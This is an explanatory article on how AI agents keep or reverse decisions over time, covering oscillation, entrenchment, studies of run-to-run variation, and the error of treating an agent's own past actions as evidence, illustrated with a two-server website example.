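# Temporal consistency in AI agents: when to keep a decision and when to change it

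## What does it mean for an agent to be consistent over time?

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sees the result. Most agents today combine a language model, a program that produces text in answer to text, with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. A long task takes many decisions, and a later decision can undo an earlier one. Temporal consistency means keeping a decision while the available information supports it, and changing it when the information no longer does. Some agents drop a sound decision for no good reason, and some keep a bad one just because they already made it.

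### The agent loop

An agent might run a website on two servers, A and B. Every ten minutes it measures each server's response time, reads its log of earlier measurements and choices, sends visitors to one of the servers and records that choice in the log. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) defines an agentic system by this cycle of observing, reasoning and acting, in which later decisions take account of earlier ones and their results.

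When an agent uses a language model, the cycle runs on text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If it returns a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a final answer.

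That growing text is the agent's record of observations, reasoning and actions, which it reads before it decides again. The agent needs this record because the model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the interface as stateless, so the developer sends the full history each time. A newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but it expires five minutes after the last request, which is too soon for an agent that checks every ten minutes. According to the same guide, developers can insert replies that the model never wrote, so a record can contain decisions that the model did not make. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the context as, in effect, the agent's state.

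A past decision can affect the next one through the record, stored notes, or the changed state of the world. Agents use notes when the record grows too long. Codex replaces the record with a shorter version, while other agents write to files or databases that they search later. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that decisions shape the notes and the notes shape later decisions, so one bad note can spoil many later steps. The state of the world is the most durable of the three. If the website's agent loses its log, the visitors are still on server B, and the agent can look that up.

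A model loses anything it works out that nobody writes down. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proved this for agents that read only the visible conversation. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and the player guesses letters. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The host must say yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the secret word isn't in the model's input, so the input is identical in both cases. The model therefore gives the same reply, or the same probabilities over possible replies, and cannot reliably stick to the word it picked. The late-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed as hosts, but a private written memory restored consistency.

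Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found the same gap with a simpler test. They told 17 models to think of a number from one to ten, then asked in separate trials whether it was one, whether it was two, and so on. If a model had settled on a number, its ten probabilities of answering "yes" would add up to 1. For seven of the models the sum was 0, because they answered "no" to every number. The website's agent has the same problem if it decides at 14:00 that it will leave server A when it gets two slow readings in a row but doesn't log that rule, because the call at 14:10 then starts without it.

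The record often keeps an agent's decision but loses the reasoning behind it, so the agent may know what it chose but not why. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses Qwen models, whose standard chat format keeps the model's replies and deletes its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, recent Claude models can use earlier reasoning only if the developer sends it back, with everything before it unchanged, to a model that can read it. Otherwise the request fails or the model answers without that reasoning.

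### Four histories of one service

Suppose server A takes 100 milliseconds on average and server B takes 110, with single measurements varying by about 15 milliseconds around those averages. The agent makes seven choices between 14:00 and 15:00, and here are four ways that hour could go.

At 14:30 a backup starts on A, and A's response time jumps to 240 milliseconds. The agent moves the visitors to B. By 14:40 the backup is over, and the agent moves them back. Both moves are justified because the circumstances changed.

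Now take away the backup. At 14:30 A happens to measure 112 and B 104, a gap well inside the usual scatter, while the three earlier checks all favoured A. The agent moves to B anyway, and returns at 14:40. The move to B is an unwarranted reversal, a change of decision that no new relevant information or changed circumstance supports. (The 14:30 measurement is new, strictly speaking. It is just far too weak to outweigh the rest of the log.)

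In another version, the agent uses only the latest measurement. Random variation puts A ahead, then B, so the agent keeps switching visitors between them for the whole hour. This repeated switching between the same few options is called oscillation.

Last, A's disk starts to fail at 14:30. A's response time climbs to 130, then 150, then 170 milliseconds, while B's stays at 110. An early entry in the log reads "A is the faster server", and the agent sticks with A until 15:00. This is entrenchment, in which an agent keeps a decision because it made it earlier, even though the available information no longer supports it.

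An obvious measure of such histories is the reversal rate, the share of consecutive pairs of decisions that differ. Seven decisions make six such pairs, so the rate is the number of changes divided by six.

| History | Choices, 14:00 to 15:00 | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backup on A, justified changes | A A A B A A A | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Chance reading, unwarranted reversal | A A A B A A A | 2 of 6 (33%) |
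| Oscillation | A B A B A B A | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Failing disk, entrenchment | A A A A A A A | 0 of 6 (0%) |

System administrators have long counted changes this way. The monitoring program Nagios keeps the last 21 checks of a service and counts how often its state changed. Seven changes out of a possible 20 give 35%, before Nagios weights recent changes more heavily than old ones. If the result is above a set threshold, Nagios marks the service as "flapping". This is a sensible alarm for a service but a poor way to grade a decision-maker, because it scores justified and unwarranted changes the same. In the table, the agent that leaves its visitors on a failing server gets zero, the best possible score.

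Language models do sometimes stick with a choice they have no grounds to prefer. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose 100 times between two planets that each paid out gold a quarter of the time. Under the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after a loss only 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 9%. In at least nine runs out of ten, each model chose one planet at least 80% of the time. The models mostly started with the first-named planet, and an early win or two was enough to fix the choice. Their total winnings were about what they would have won by choosing at random, so sticking with one planet gave them no advantage. All three models are now old, and the set-up allowed only a single character of output, so they could not reason before they chose.

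Consistency becomes harmful when the world changes. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model meant to stand in for human participants in psychology experiments, on a task where one option gave a reward 80% of the time for 50 trials and then became the worse one. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing that option every time after the change.

### Two errors that pull against each other

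A fair measure has to separate changing without reason from staying without reason, so the experimenter must know when there was a reason. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) measures the first error with a card-sorting test. The player must work out a hidden matching rule from feedback, and the researchers counted how often a player dropped a strategy after five or more correct matches in a row, without "incorrect" feedback to prompt the change.

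Reducing one error tends to raise the other. In the two-server example, if the agent always follows the latest measurement, B looks faster about 32% of the time by chance alone. The agent therefore spends about a third of the day on the wrong server, with a reversal rate of around 43%, even though neither server has changed. If it averages the last six checks instead, the scatter shrinks and B looks faster only 12% of the time. But if A slows to 130 milliseconds, an agent that follows the latest measurement moves to B at the next check about five times in six. The six-check average still includes readings from before the slowdown, so on average B looks faster only from the third check onward. Requiring a set margin before any switch, which engineers call hysteresis, involves a similar trade-off.

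Statisticians who study how to detect a change in a stream of data must trade off two errors, false alarms and detection delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) treats this trade-off as the field's central problem. In its worked example, one procedure detects the change 60 samples late, and an attempt to detect it sooner causes a false alarm at sample 112.

For language-model agents, the agent's own notes can serve as the old readings. Mouseli and Moayedi gave their agents files to move, some of them locked, while a background job kept switching locks and announced which file it had switched but not whether that file was now locked. They compared agents that could read their earlier notes with agents that could not, first with no reasoning before the action. When a note correctly described a file as locked, having the notes cut forbidden moves by the small model Qwen3-8B from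 19 to 3 in 75 cases. But the same trust in the notes raised forbidden moves from 10 to 31 in 75 when a note described the file as unlocked and the job then locked it.

However, the trade-off holds only for an agent that uses its information equally well before and after the adjustment. When Mouseli and Moayedi let Qwen3-8B reason again before acting, with its notes still in view, its forbidden moves fell from 31 to 21. Better measurements would also help the website's agent on both sides of the trade-off.

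### What consistency over time is not

Much of the literature uses "consistency" to mean that separate runs from the same starting point give the same decisions, which is better called reproducibility. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score it by running each task several times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. The "decision flip rate" in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares repeated identical trials, so it differs from the reversal rate despite the similar name. Dianhuan Lin of the monitoring company Datadog makes the same kind of comparison in *LLM Flip-Flops* (2026), a QCon San Francisco talk, and says most flips occur where the evidence is incomplete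 and experts might disagree.

An agent can have either property without the other. If ten copies of the website's agent start from the same log, five might stay on A all day and five on B. No copy ever reverses itself, but which option each one picks is a matter of chance. A simple program that follows the latest measurement will make the same choices each time it gets the same readings, but it will switch between A and B all day.

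Drift is a gradual change in which no single step looks like a reversal. The website's agent might tolerate 150 milliseconds in the morning, 160 at noon and 200 by evening, each time because the last figure in its log was only a little lower. Huang and colleagues use the term "concept drift" for something more abrupt. They had models think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, stopping if no object could fit all the answers. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average, and 13.5% of its runs reached the end. They attribute the failures to the model not having privately chosen an object. But when they named the object to the model at every step, only 21% of runs reached the end, so most of the failures must have another cause.

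Looping is a failure to stop. An agent that restarts server A, sees an error, and keeps restarting it forever has a reversal rate of zero and no decision to reconsider. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) attributes the fault to the lack of a limit on repetition rather than the loop itself, since every agent runs in a loop and most do so harmlessly.

Economists use "time inconsistency" more narrowly, for a plan that the planner will predictably want to abandon later. At 14:00 the agent schedules an update of server A for 15:00, which will slow things down for ten minutes but make them faster for the whole evening. At 15:00 the slowdown is immediate, so the agent postpones the update until 16:00, and then postpones it again. It has learned nothing new, and anyone who knew how heavily it weighs the present could have predicted the delay. Reversals caused by noise are not predictable in this way.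 *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to testing for time inconsistency with a version of the marshmallow test, in which agents built on eight models could wait or claim a reward early, over 84,540 runs. An early claim is time-inconsistent only if the agent had planned to wait, and some agents may have preferred the early reward from the start.

### What a past decision can carry

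An agent's earlier choice can still matter even if the agent can look at the servers again. The choice can reflect useful information, others can be relying on it as a commitment, and changing it can take extra work.

The choice of A at 14:00 may reflect measurements that are no longer in the log. *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change* (Hirshleifer and Welch, 2002) models a person or firm that remembers its past actions but not the reasons for them, much like a language model whose reasoning is no longer in the record. Without that memory, the person or firm sticks with old policies more than one with full recall would in a stable environment, but can stick with them less in a volatile one. A companion paper, *Institutional Memory, Inertia and Impulsiveness* (Welch and Hirshleifer), adds that a policy the firm has followed only briefly reveals little about the reasons for it.

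The commitment matters whether or not A was the right choice, because a second agent may have relied on it when scheduling repairs on B for 15:00. If the first agent moves the visitors to B at 14:50 to save a few milliseconds, they land on a machine that is about to go down. The first agent therefore has a reason to keep them on A until it has warned the second.

Changing a decision also causes disruption and extra work. Moving the visitors cuts off open connections, and the other server has to load its data again. Similarly, Bolin explains that Codex can no longer reuse its earlier computation when someone changes the tools or the model partway through a conversation. These losses are still to come, so they count against switching even if the original choice was a mistake. The hours already spent tuning A do not count, because they are gone whichever server is used next.

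When A's disk fails that afternoon, these reasons for following the old log entry are all weak. The new measurements supersede the information in it, nobody has planned around A, and dropping a few connections is better than staying on a failing machine.

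## How often do language-model agents reverse or contradict themselves?

In several 2026 studies, between a tenth and a fifth of language models' verdicts changed when the models were run again on the same material. These studies compare separate runs, so they measure reproducibility. Far fewer researchers have studied whether a model changes its decision within one run, and the largest experiment of that kind stops at the first change.

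### The same question, ten times

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one passage of text. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a text or submit an answer. Agents using four different models each tried 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions appeared in each set of ten runs.

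| Model | Average number of sequences in ten runs | Accuracy on questions with one or two sequences | Accuracy on questions with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |

The agents were right more often on questions where they behaved the same way each time. Much of this is due to difficulty, since agents tend to be both more consistent and more accurate on easy questions. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between the number of different sequences and accuracy was still fairly strong for Gemini (−0.49), but it was weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each) and close to zero for Claude (0.01).

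Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. According to Mehta, the first search query largely determines the rest of the run. Runs can therefore diverge from each other without the agent reversing a decision within any of them.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a similar test on office work, such as finding a free slot in a calendar. Six models did 19 tasks ten times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order in which an agent called its tools and 0.69 for the details it passed to them, such as search terms and dates.

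The variation in details did no measurable harm, but changes in the choice or order of tools were associated with failure. The more consistent combinations of model and task got 90% of runs right, compared with 61% for the less consistent ones. Here too, most first differences between runs (60%) appeared in the first two steps. Even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so this early divergence is not very surprising.

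The score for details was 0.52 for vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for clear ones. There are several sensible ways to help someone prepare for a meeting, so some of this variation isn't a fault.

Both studies kept the wording of each task fixed. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, also reworded the tasks or altered the surroundings, such as by renaming variables in the code agents had to repair. Agents that coped well with new wording often did badly when the surroundings changed. Raj and colleagues suggest giving more weight to differences late in a run, since agents usually spend the early steps gathering information.

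### When every run makes the same mistake

Repeated runs expose only errors that vary from run to run. If the website's agent always mixes up the two columns in its log, ten copies of it will all send the visitors to the slower server.

Mehta's HotpotQA results contain many such errors. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2 points, although it should help if each run goes wrong independently. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the four models, but left about four in ten questions unanswered. It hardly helped Gemini. Claude varied least of the four, and 61% of its errors fell on questions where it had behaved consistently, compared with 25% for Llama, so rerunning reveals a smaller share of errors for Claude than for the other models.

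The pattern is stronger in programming. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 real bug reports from open-source Python projects and ran each model five times per bug. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, and 44% of its fixes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the bugs, all five of its fixes failed. Llama 4 Maverick submitted five failed fixes on 33 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on seven and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four.

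Mehta thinks the agents misread the bug the same way each time. GPT-5's failed fixes for one bug scored 0.27 on a measure of shared text, against 0.01 for fixes to unrelated bugs. This is weak evidence, since any two attempts at the same bug will probably edit the same part of the program. Stronger evidence is that on most bugs either all five runs succeeded or none did, which is hard to explain by bad luck on individual runs. Asking the agent to state its understanding of the bug before editing barely changed the success rate, which went from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5 and from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude.

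A developer can also make an agent's runs agree by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, to zero. When Mehta did this in a small test on 20 HotpotQA questions, Claude followed the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each question. Its accuracy was 85%, the same as at the higher setting. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), a study of trading agents, combined zero temperature with software that keeps other users' requests from affecting a reply. Identical prompts then produced identical replies more than 99.8% of the time, even weeks apart. This helps anyone trying to reproduce a fault, but it doesn't improve the agent's decisions.

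### Close calls

More capable models still vary from run to run. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents examined simulated data and gave a yes-or-no conclusion on whether investment returns were predictable. Two runs on identical data disagreed 12% of the time for Anthropic's Opus, 15% for OpenAI's Sol and 20% for OpenAI's Terra. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, was far less consistent. When the data contained a faint pattern, all three of its runs agreed on only 15% of the 20 samples. With so few samples, that rate can't be distinguished from the 25% expected if each run had answered by coin toss.

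Totals can also hide individual reversals. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) asked a language model to recommend a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, then asked again. The second recommendation was different for 15% of respondents, but each party's share of the recommendations was almost the same because changes in one direction cancelled out changes in the other.

Investment judgments change at similar rates. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 read quarterly filings and earnings calls from large American companies. The models labelled each document bearish, neutral or bullish, roughly equivalent to sell, hold or buy. Two readings of the same document gave the same label about 90% of the time. When the researchers averaged three readings before choosing a label, repeating the procedure still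 changed 7.0% of labels for filings and 5.7% for earnings calls.

Those figures average over the two models. Klement (2026), in *Flippin' heck*, a newsletter article about the study, puts the Gemini model at about 11% for filings and 9% for calls. If both sets of figures describe the same runs, Claude Haiku's rates were only about 3% and 2%. Klement counts the changed labels as wrong recommendations, but Lee and colleagues compared the labels with one another, not with the shares' later performance, so a change doesn't show which label was right or whether the document clearly favoured either.

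Models tend to change their verdicts in cases where they were nearly undecided. Suppose a model scores how likely it is that server A is the better choice, and picks A whenever the score is above 0.5. The score varies randomly from run to run, say with a standard deviation of 0.05. If it averages 0.70, it will almost never fall below 0.5. If it averages 0.52, it will fall below 0.5 about a third of the time, and two runs will disagree about 45% of the time.

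*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides the best direct evidence on this question. In it, a model called Jev assessed the same student chemistry answers five times, each time giving the probability that an answer met a marking criterion. For most answers, the probability changed at least slightly between passes, but the verdict changed for only about 3%, all with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. This fits the view of Datadog's Dianhuan Lin that most flips occur where experts might disagree too.

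Such reversals are sometimes harmless because the options are about equally good. An agent choosing between servers that respond in 100 and 101 milliseconds loses little whichever it picks. But a probability near 0.5 can also reflect uncertainty about which of two very different options is right. If a disk might be about to fail, an agent may be equally likely to leave it alone or replace it, even though one of those choices could lead to data loss.

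Lee and colleagues also found that the models changed their decisions far more often when they read another model's short summary in place of the full document than when they reread the same document. With summaries, the label changed for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls. The summaries kept the headline results but dropped many of the caveats and comparisons. In filings, this context made up 25% of the facts in the original and 9% in the summary. Putting the missing context back restored the original label in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16% to 19% when the researchers added the same number of other facts. An agent that shortens its own record may similarly change its decision even though nothing in the world has changed.

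### When the input is noisy

A working agent gets new input at every step, much of it noisy, and this can cause reversals that don't show up when a model is rerun on an identical prompt. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of noisy input from the variation between identical reruns by asking seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, what share of a household's savings should go into stocks.

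The prompts described 800 real American households from a survey that had asked people twice, two years apart, how much financial risk they would take. Among surveyed households where the same person replied both times, 41% changed their answer. Bakshi and colleagues changed only that answer in the prompts. Repeating the same prompt moved the recommended share by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When the household's answer had changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points.

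These models returned only a number, but in *AI Financial Advice* (2026), one model wrote advice in prose and a second model converted it into percentages. Most of the variation between repeated runs came from differences in the prose rather than from the conversion.

A changed answer is new information, so the advice ought to move somewhat. The question is how far, and Bakshi and colleagues take a formula from the theory of psychological testing to work it out:

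estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m)

Here x is the client's answer, and m is the answer predicted from the client's age, income and other facts. The weight λ is how much to trust the new answer over the prediction. It equals (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²), where ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers and R² is the share of the variation in answers that can be predicted from those facts. In the survey ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.33. If a client's answer moves by one level, an adviser should shift its estimate of the client's attitude by a third of a level.

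By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have. The exact excess is uncertain because the formula treats every changed answer as noise, but the two interviews fell on either side of the 2008 financial crisis, and some people must have had good reason to become more cautious. If the answers were much more reliable than the survey suggests (ρ = 0.8), six of the models would still overreact by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right.

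The chance reading that sent the website's agent to server B was weak evidence of the same kind. Bakshi and colleagues tried two remedies in a test where each client's answer changed by one level. One was a line in the prompt warning that such answers are unreliable. It cut the unwanted movement from 33.5 points to 17.8, but it also caused the opposite error by halving the response to changes that the client meant. In the main set of households, the warning also raised the share of savings that clients who had refused all risk were advised to put in stocks, from 4% to 22%.

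Asking the client whether the change was deliberate worked much better. If the client said it was a mistake, the unwanted movement fell to 1.9 points. If the client confirmed the change, the advice moved slightly further than it had without the question. The researchers scripted both the question and the replies, and real clients answer less clearly. Still, the result shows how an agent can avoid the trade-off between the two errors by collecting more information.

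### Changes of mind within one run

The largest test of consistency within single runs is the marshmallow experiment in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. At each of 20 steps, the agent could wait or claim one marshmallow, and an agent that waited to the end got two. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung varied whether agents could see what others did, whether they had to question themselves before acting, and what character they played. They tested each of the eight models under 64 combinations of these conditions.

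The analysis uses two tools from medical studies of how long patients live. A survival curve shows the share of runs still waiting after each step. The hazard is the chance that an agent that has waited until a given step claims at that step. The hazard at the first step was about 6.2%, so the curve dropped to 93.8%. By the end it had dropped to about 82.4%, which works out at an average hazard of roughly 0.7% at each later step.

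17.6% of agents claimed early. This seems to be an average over the 512 combinations of model and conditions, since the raw counts, 14,025 claims in 84,540 runs, give 16.6%. About a third of these agents claimed at the first step, before they had made any decision to wait, so only the rest abandoned a course they had been following. For Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, the chance that an agent still waiting would claim rose again in the last six steps, when it had already waited a long time and the larger reward was close.

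The character an agent played mattered most. Agents told they were children had 8.65 times the odds of claiming the marshmallow as those told they were adults, and characters who craved marshmallows had about four times the odds of those with no stated taste. Without assigned characters, nearly every agent waited to the end. A model that plays a hungry child and eats the marshmallow is arguably following its instructions, so the 17.6% figure is little evidence of how often an ordinary agent gives up on a plan. The models were also small or old, even by the standards of early 2026.

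The researchers also looked for contradictions in the text that agents wrote just before claiming early. They counted a text as contradictory if it contained both a statement in favour of waiting and one in favour of claiming. They measured how densely an agent reasoned by counting words such as "because", "if" and "but" per 100 words. From the quarter of texts with the least dense reasoning to the quarter with the most, the shares with contradictions were 0.43%, 1.54%, 1.15% and 1.89%. The correlation between reasoning density and contradiction was close to zero, at 0.040.

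Even the small correlation between reasoning and inconsistency may come partly from the method. "I should wait, but I'll eat it" counts as a contradiction, and its "but" also counts as reasoning. Most people would call that sentence weak-willed rather than contradictory. The researchers conclude that more reasoning goes with more inconsistency, but their evidence is weak because the correlation is so small and comes from runs that had already ended in a claim. Their experiment offers slightly better evidence on whether deliberation helps. Agents that had to question themselves had 10% higher odds of claiming than agents that could choose whether to question themselves.

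Because a claim ends the run, the experiment can show that an agent gave up waiting, but not whether it would later have resumed it.

The trading agents in *TrustTrade* (2026) come closer to showing repeated changes. Each agent analyzed its decision in several stages, and ordinary versions often reversed themselves before settling on a final action. Filtering out information that different models did not agree on made the stages more consistent. But the study compares the stages of a single decision with its outcome, whereas an agent that runs a website makes a new decision every ten minutes. Mehta's programming study includes a detector for agents that repeat the same three commands at least three times, which catches loops rather than reversals.

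None of these studies measures how often an agent switches back and forth between the same options in one long run. The rerun figures allow a rough guess for an agent that ignores its record and decides afresh each time. The website's agent makes 144 decisions a day, which form 143 consecutive pairs. If every decision were as close as those in the study of investment returns, and the agent were as variable as Opus, the two decisions would differ in 12% of the pairs. The agent would then move its visitors about 17 times a day with no change in either server.

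A real agent reads its record of earlier decisions, which could make reversals more or less frequent. Seeing "A" in the log six times may stop an agent from wavering, or it may keep the agent on A even after the disk starts to fail. Errors in the record can also lead to new ones, and a user's objection can make a model drop an answer it had been defending.

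## Are an agent's own past actions evidence about the world?

An agent's own past actions are usually not evidence about the world. If the website's agent chose server A because of the readings in its log, the entry "A" adds no information to those readings, however often it appears. A past choice is evidence only if whoever made it knew something that the agent reading the log does not. A model that learns by predicting what people write can easily mistake its own past choices for evidence, because the people it learned from often knew more than they wrote down.

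### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, explains the mistake with two closed boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model learns from many such rounds to predict what happens, but it never gets the expert's information.

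As a predictor, the model does well. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert opens box 1, it is rightly certain that the prize is there. Write θ for the box with the prize and *a* for the box opened. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) P(θ′)

where the sum runs over both boxes. For box 1 this is (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

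Now the model has to pick a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it applies the same formula to its own pick, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the real probability is still one half. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2 instead.

The term that causes the trouble is P(a | θ), the chance of opening box *a* when the prize is in box θ. For the expert it is 1 or 0, because the location of the prize settled the choice. For the model it is ½ wherever the prize is, because nothing connects the prize to a random pick. With that value in the formula, the term appears in every part of the fraction and cancels:

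P(θ | do(a)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, which means the agent set it, so the action gives no evidence about earlier hidden facts. Using an action as ordinary evidence, as in the first formula, is called conditioning on it.

An intervention blocks only inferences about what came before. Moving the visitors to server B is still a good reason to expect more load on B. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice came first and determined where the prize went, the choice really would reveal its location. An agent can also learn from the result of its action. If *o* is what it finds in the box, the two formulas become

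P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The second formula keeps the evidence from the result and drops the evidence from the choice.

A model that treats its own actions as evidence can become more confident in a choice after it fails. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts with no idea which is best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its play as an intervention, the probability that machine 3 is the best falls from 20% to about 8%. If it conditions on its play, the probability rises to 33%. An expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best machine than if it isn't,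 while a loss on machine 3 is only three times as likely if it isn't the best. Each losing play of machine 3 therefore doubles its odds of being the best relative to each of the others.

In the simulation, the agent settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs with conditioning. In all three runs with intervention, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of the twenty rounds. Six short runs are weak evidence by themselves, but their results are consistent with the arithmetic.

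### Where the hidden cause comes from

The mistake depends on a hidden common cause. The location of the prize, which the model can't see, affects both the expert's choice and what is in the opened box. Such causes are common in text that people write. An administrator might move a website's visitors to A after an alarm about B's disk, and log only "moved to A". A model trained on thousands of these logs could learn that the phrase often means B has a problem. If it then moves visitors to A more or less at random and reads its own entry, it may infer that B has a problem.

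*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example about facts. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". That guess is now part of the model's input, where it looks like it was written by someone who knew who the author was, so the model may repeat it with more confidence.

As Ortega and colleagues note, conditioning on actions does no harm if there is no hidden common cause. The two formulas also give the same predictions when the model observes the prize's location before it chooses. When its observations reveal nearly everything about the hidden cause, the difference is too small to matter. The website's agent should therefore be fairly safe from this error if its log contains every reading and alarm, and much less safe if it has to guess what they were.

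### Learning from its own attempts

A larger model or more recordings of experts would not remove the delusion, because the model's prediction is already correct for experts and goes wrong only when the model applies it to itself. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what the right action would have been. This requires an expert throughout training, but Douglas and colleagues show that feedback from the world can be enough.

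They tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches and opens when all of them match a secret code. The first ten switches of the code were the same in every game and the last five were random. The recorded experts knew the whole code, flipped only the switches that were wrong, and always opened the lock. A small model trained on these games could learn the first ten settings but had no way of knowing the last five. It also learned that the lock opens when an expert has finished with the last switches. So after flipping some of those switches itself, more or less at random, it predicted success.

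Douglas and colleagues then trained the model further on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. They measured the delusion by how far the model's predicted chance of success was from the true one, using a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The score fell from 1.39 to 0.18. (A model that is certain of success when the true chance is one in four would score 1.39.)

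In their proof, the experts' actions depend on hidden facts, but the model's actions in its own games are independent of them. The success rate after each of the model's actions is therefore the true rate for someone who doesn't know those facts, so ordinary prediction on this data gives the same answer as the do formula.

However, better predictions hardly improved the model's play. It opened the lock in 16.3% of games before the extra training and 17.1% after, because the training removed the delusion but didn't supply the last five settings. A model trained only on random moves opened the lock in 0.05% of games, so the expert recordings were useful despite the delusion they caused.

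Developers now routinely train language models on their own outputs, with feedback on the results. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this training helps partly because it reduces the delusion. If so, current agents should be less prone to it than a pure text predictor would be. But the researchers tested only small models on simple games.

### One reading, counted three times

An agent can miscount its evidence even when there are no hidden causes. Suppose servers A and B are equally likely to be faster, and the website's agent takes one quick reading that is right 70% of the time, about as reliable as a single measurement of the two servers. The reading favours A, so the probability that A is faster is now 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. The agent chooses A and logs the choice.

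At the next check, the agent has no new reading, but it sees "A" in the log and counts it as a second, independent reading. It multiplies the odds by 7/3 again and gets 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. It logs A once more, counts that entry too, and reaches 343 to 27, or 0.93. The probability that A is right is still 0.7, because the agent has received no new evidence since the first reading.

New readings may not rescue the agent. The table follows one that counts its latest choice once after every reading.

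| Event | Correct probability that A is faster | Probability for the agent that counts its choices |
|---|---|---|
| A reading favours A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The agent rereads its choice of A | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| A reading favours B | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The agent rereads its choice of A | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| A reading favours B | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Each new reading for B exactly cancels the agent's last vote for A, so the agent never changes its mind. After ten readings in a row for B, the correct probability that A is faster is about 1 in 2,000, but the agent still puts it at 0.70. One early reading and a bad rule for using the log are enough to entrench the agent completely.

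### When an old choice is evidence

Now suppose the log records the 14:00 choice of A but not the reading behind it. The earlier agent is then like the expert, because it knew something the later agent doesn't. If it followed a single reading that is right 70% of the time, it would have picked A 70% of the time when A was faster and 30% of the time when B was. P(a | θ) now depends on θ, so the later agent should condition on the choice, which brings its probability that A is faster to 0.70.

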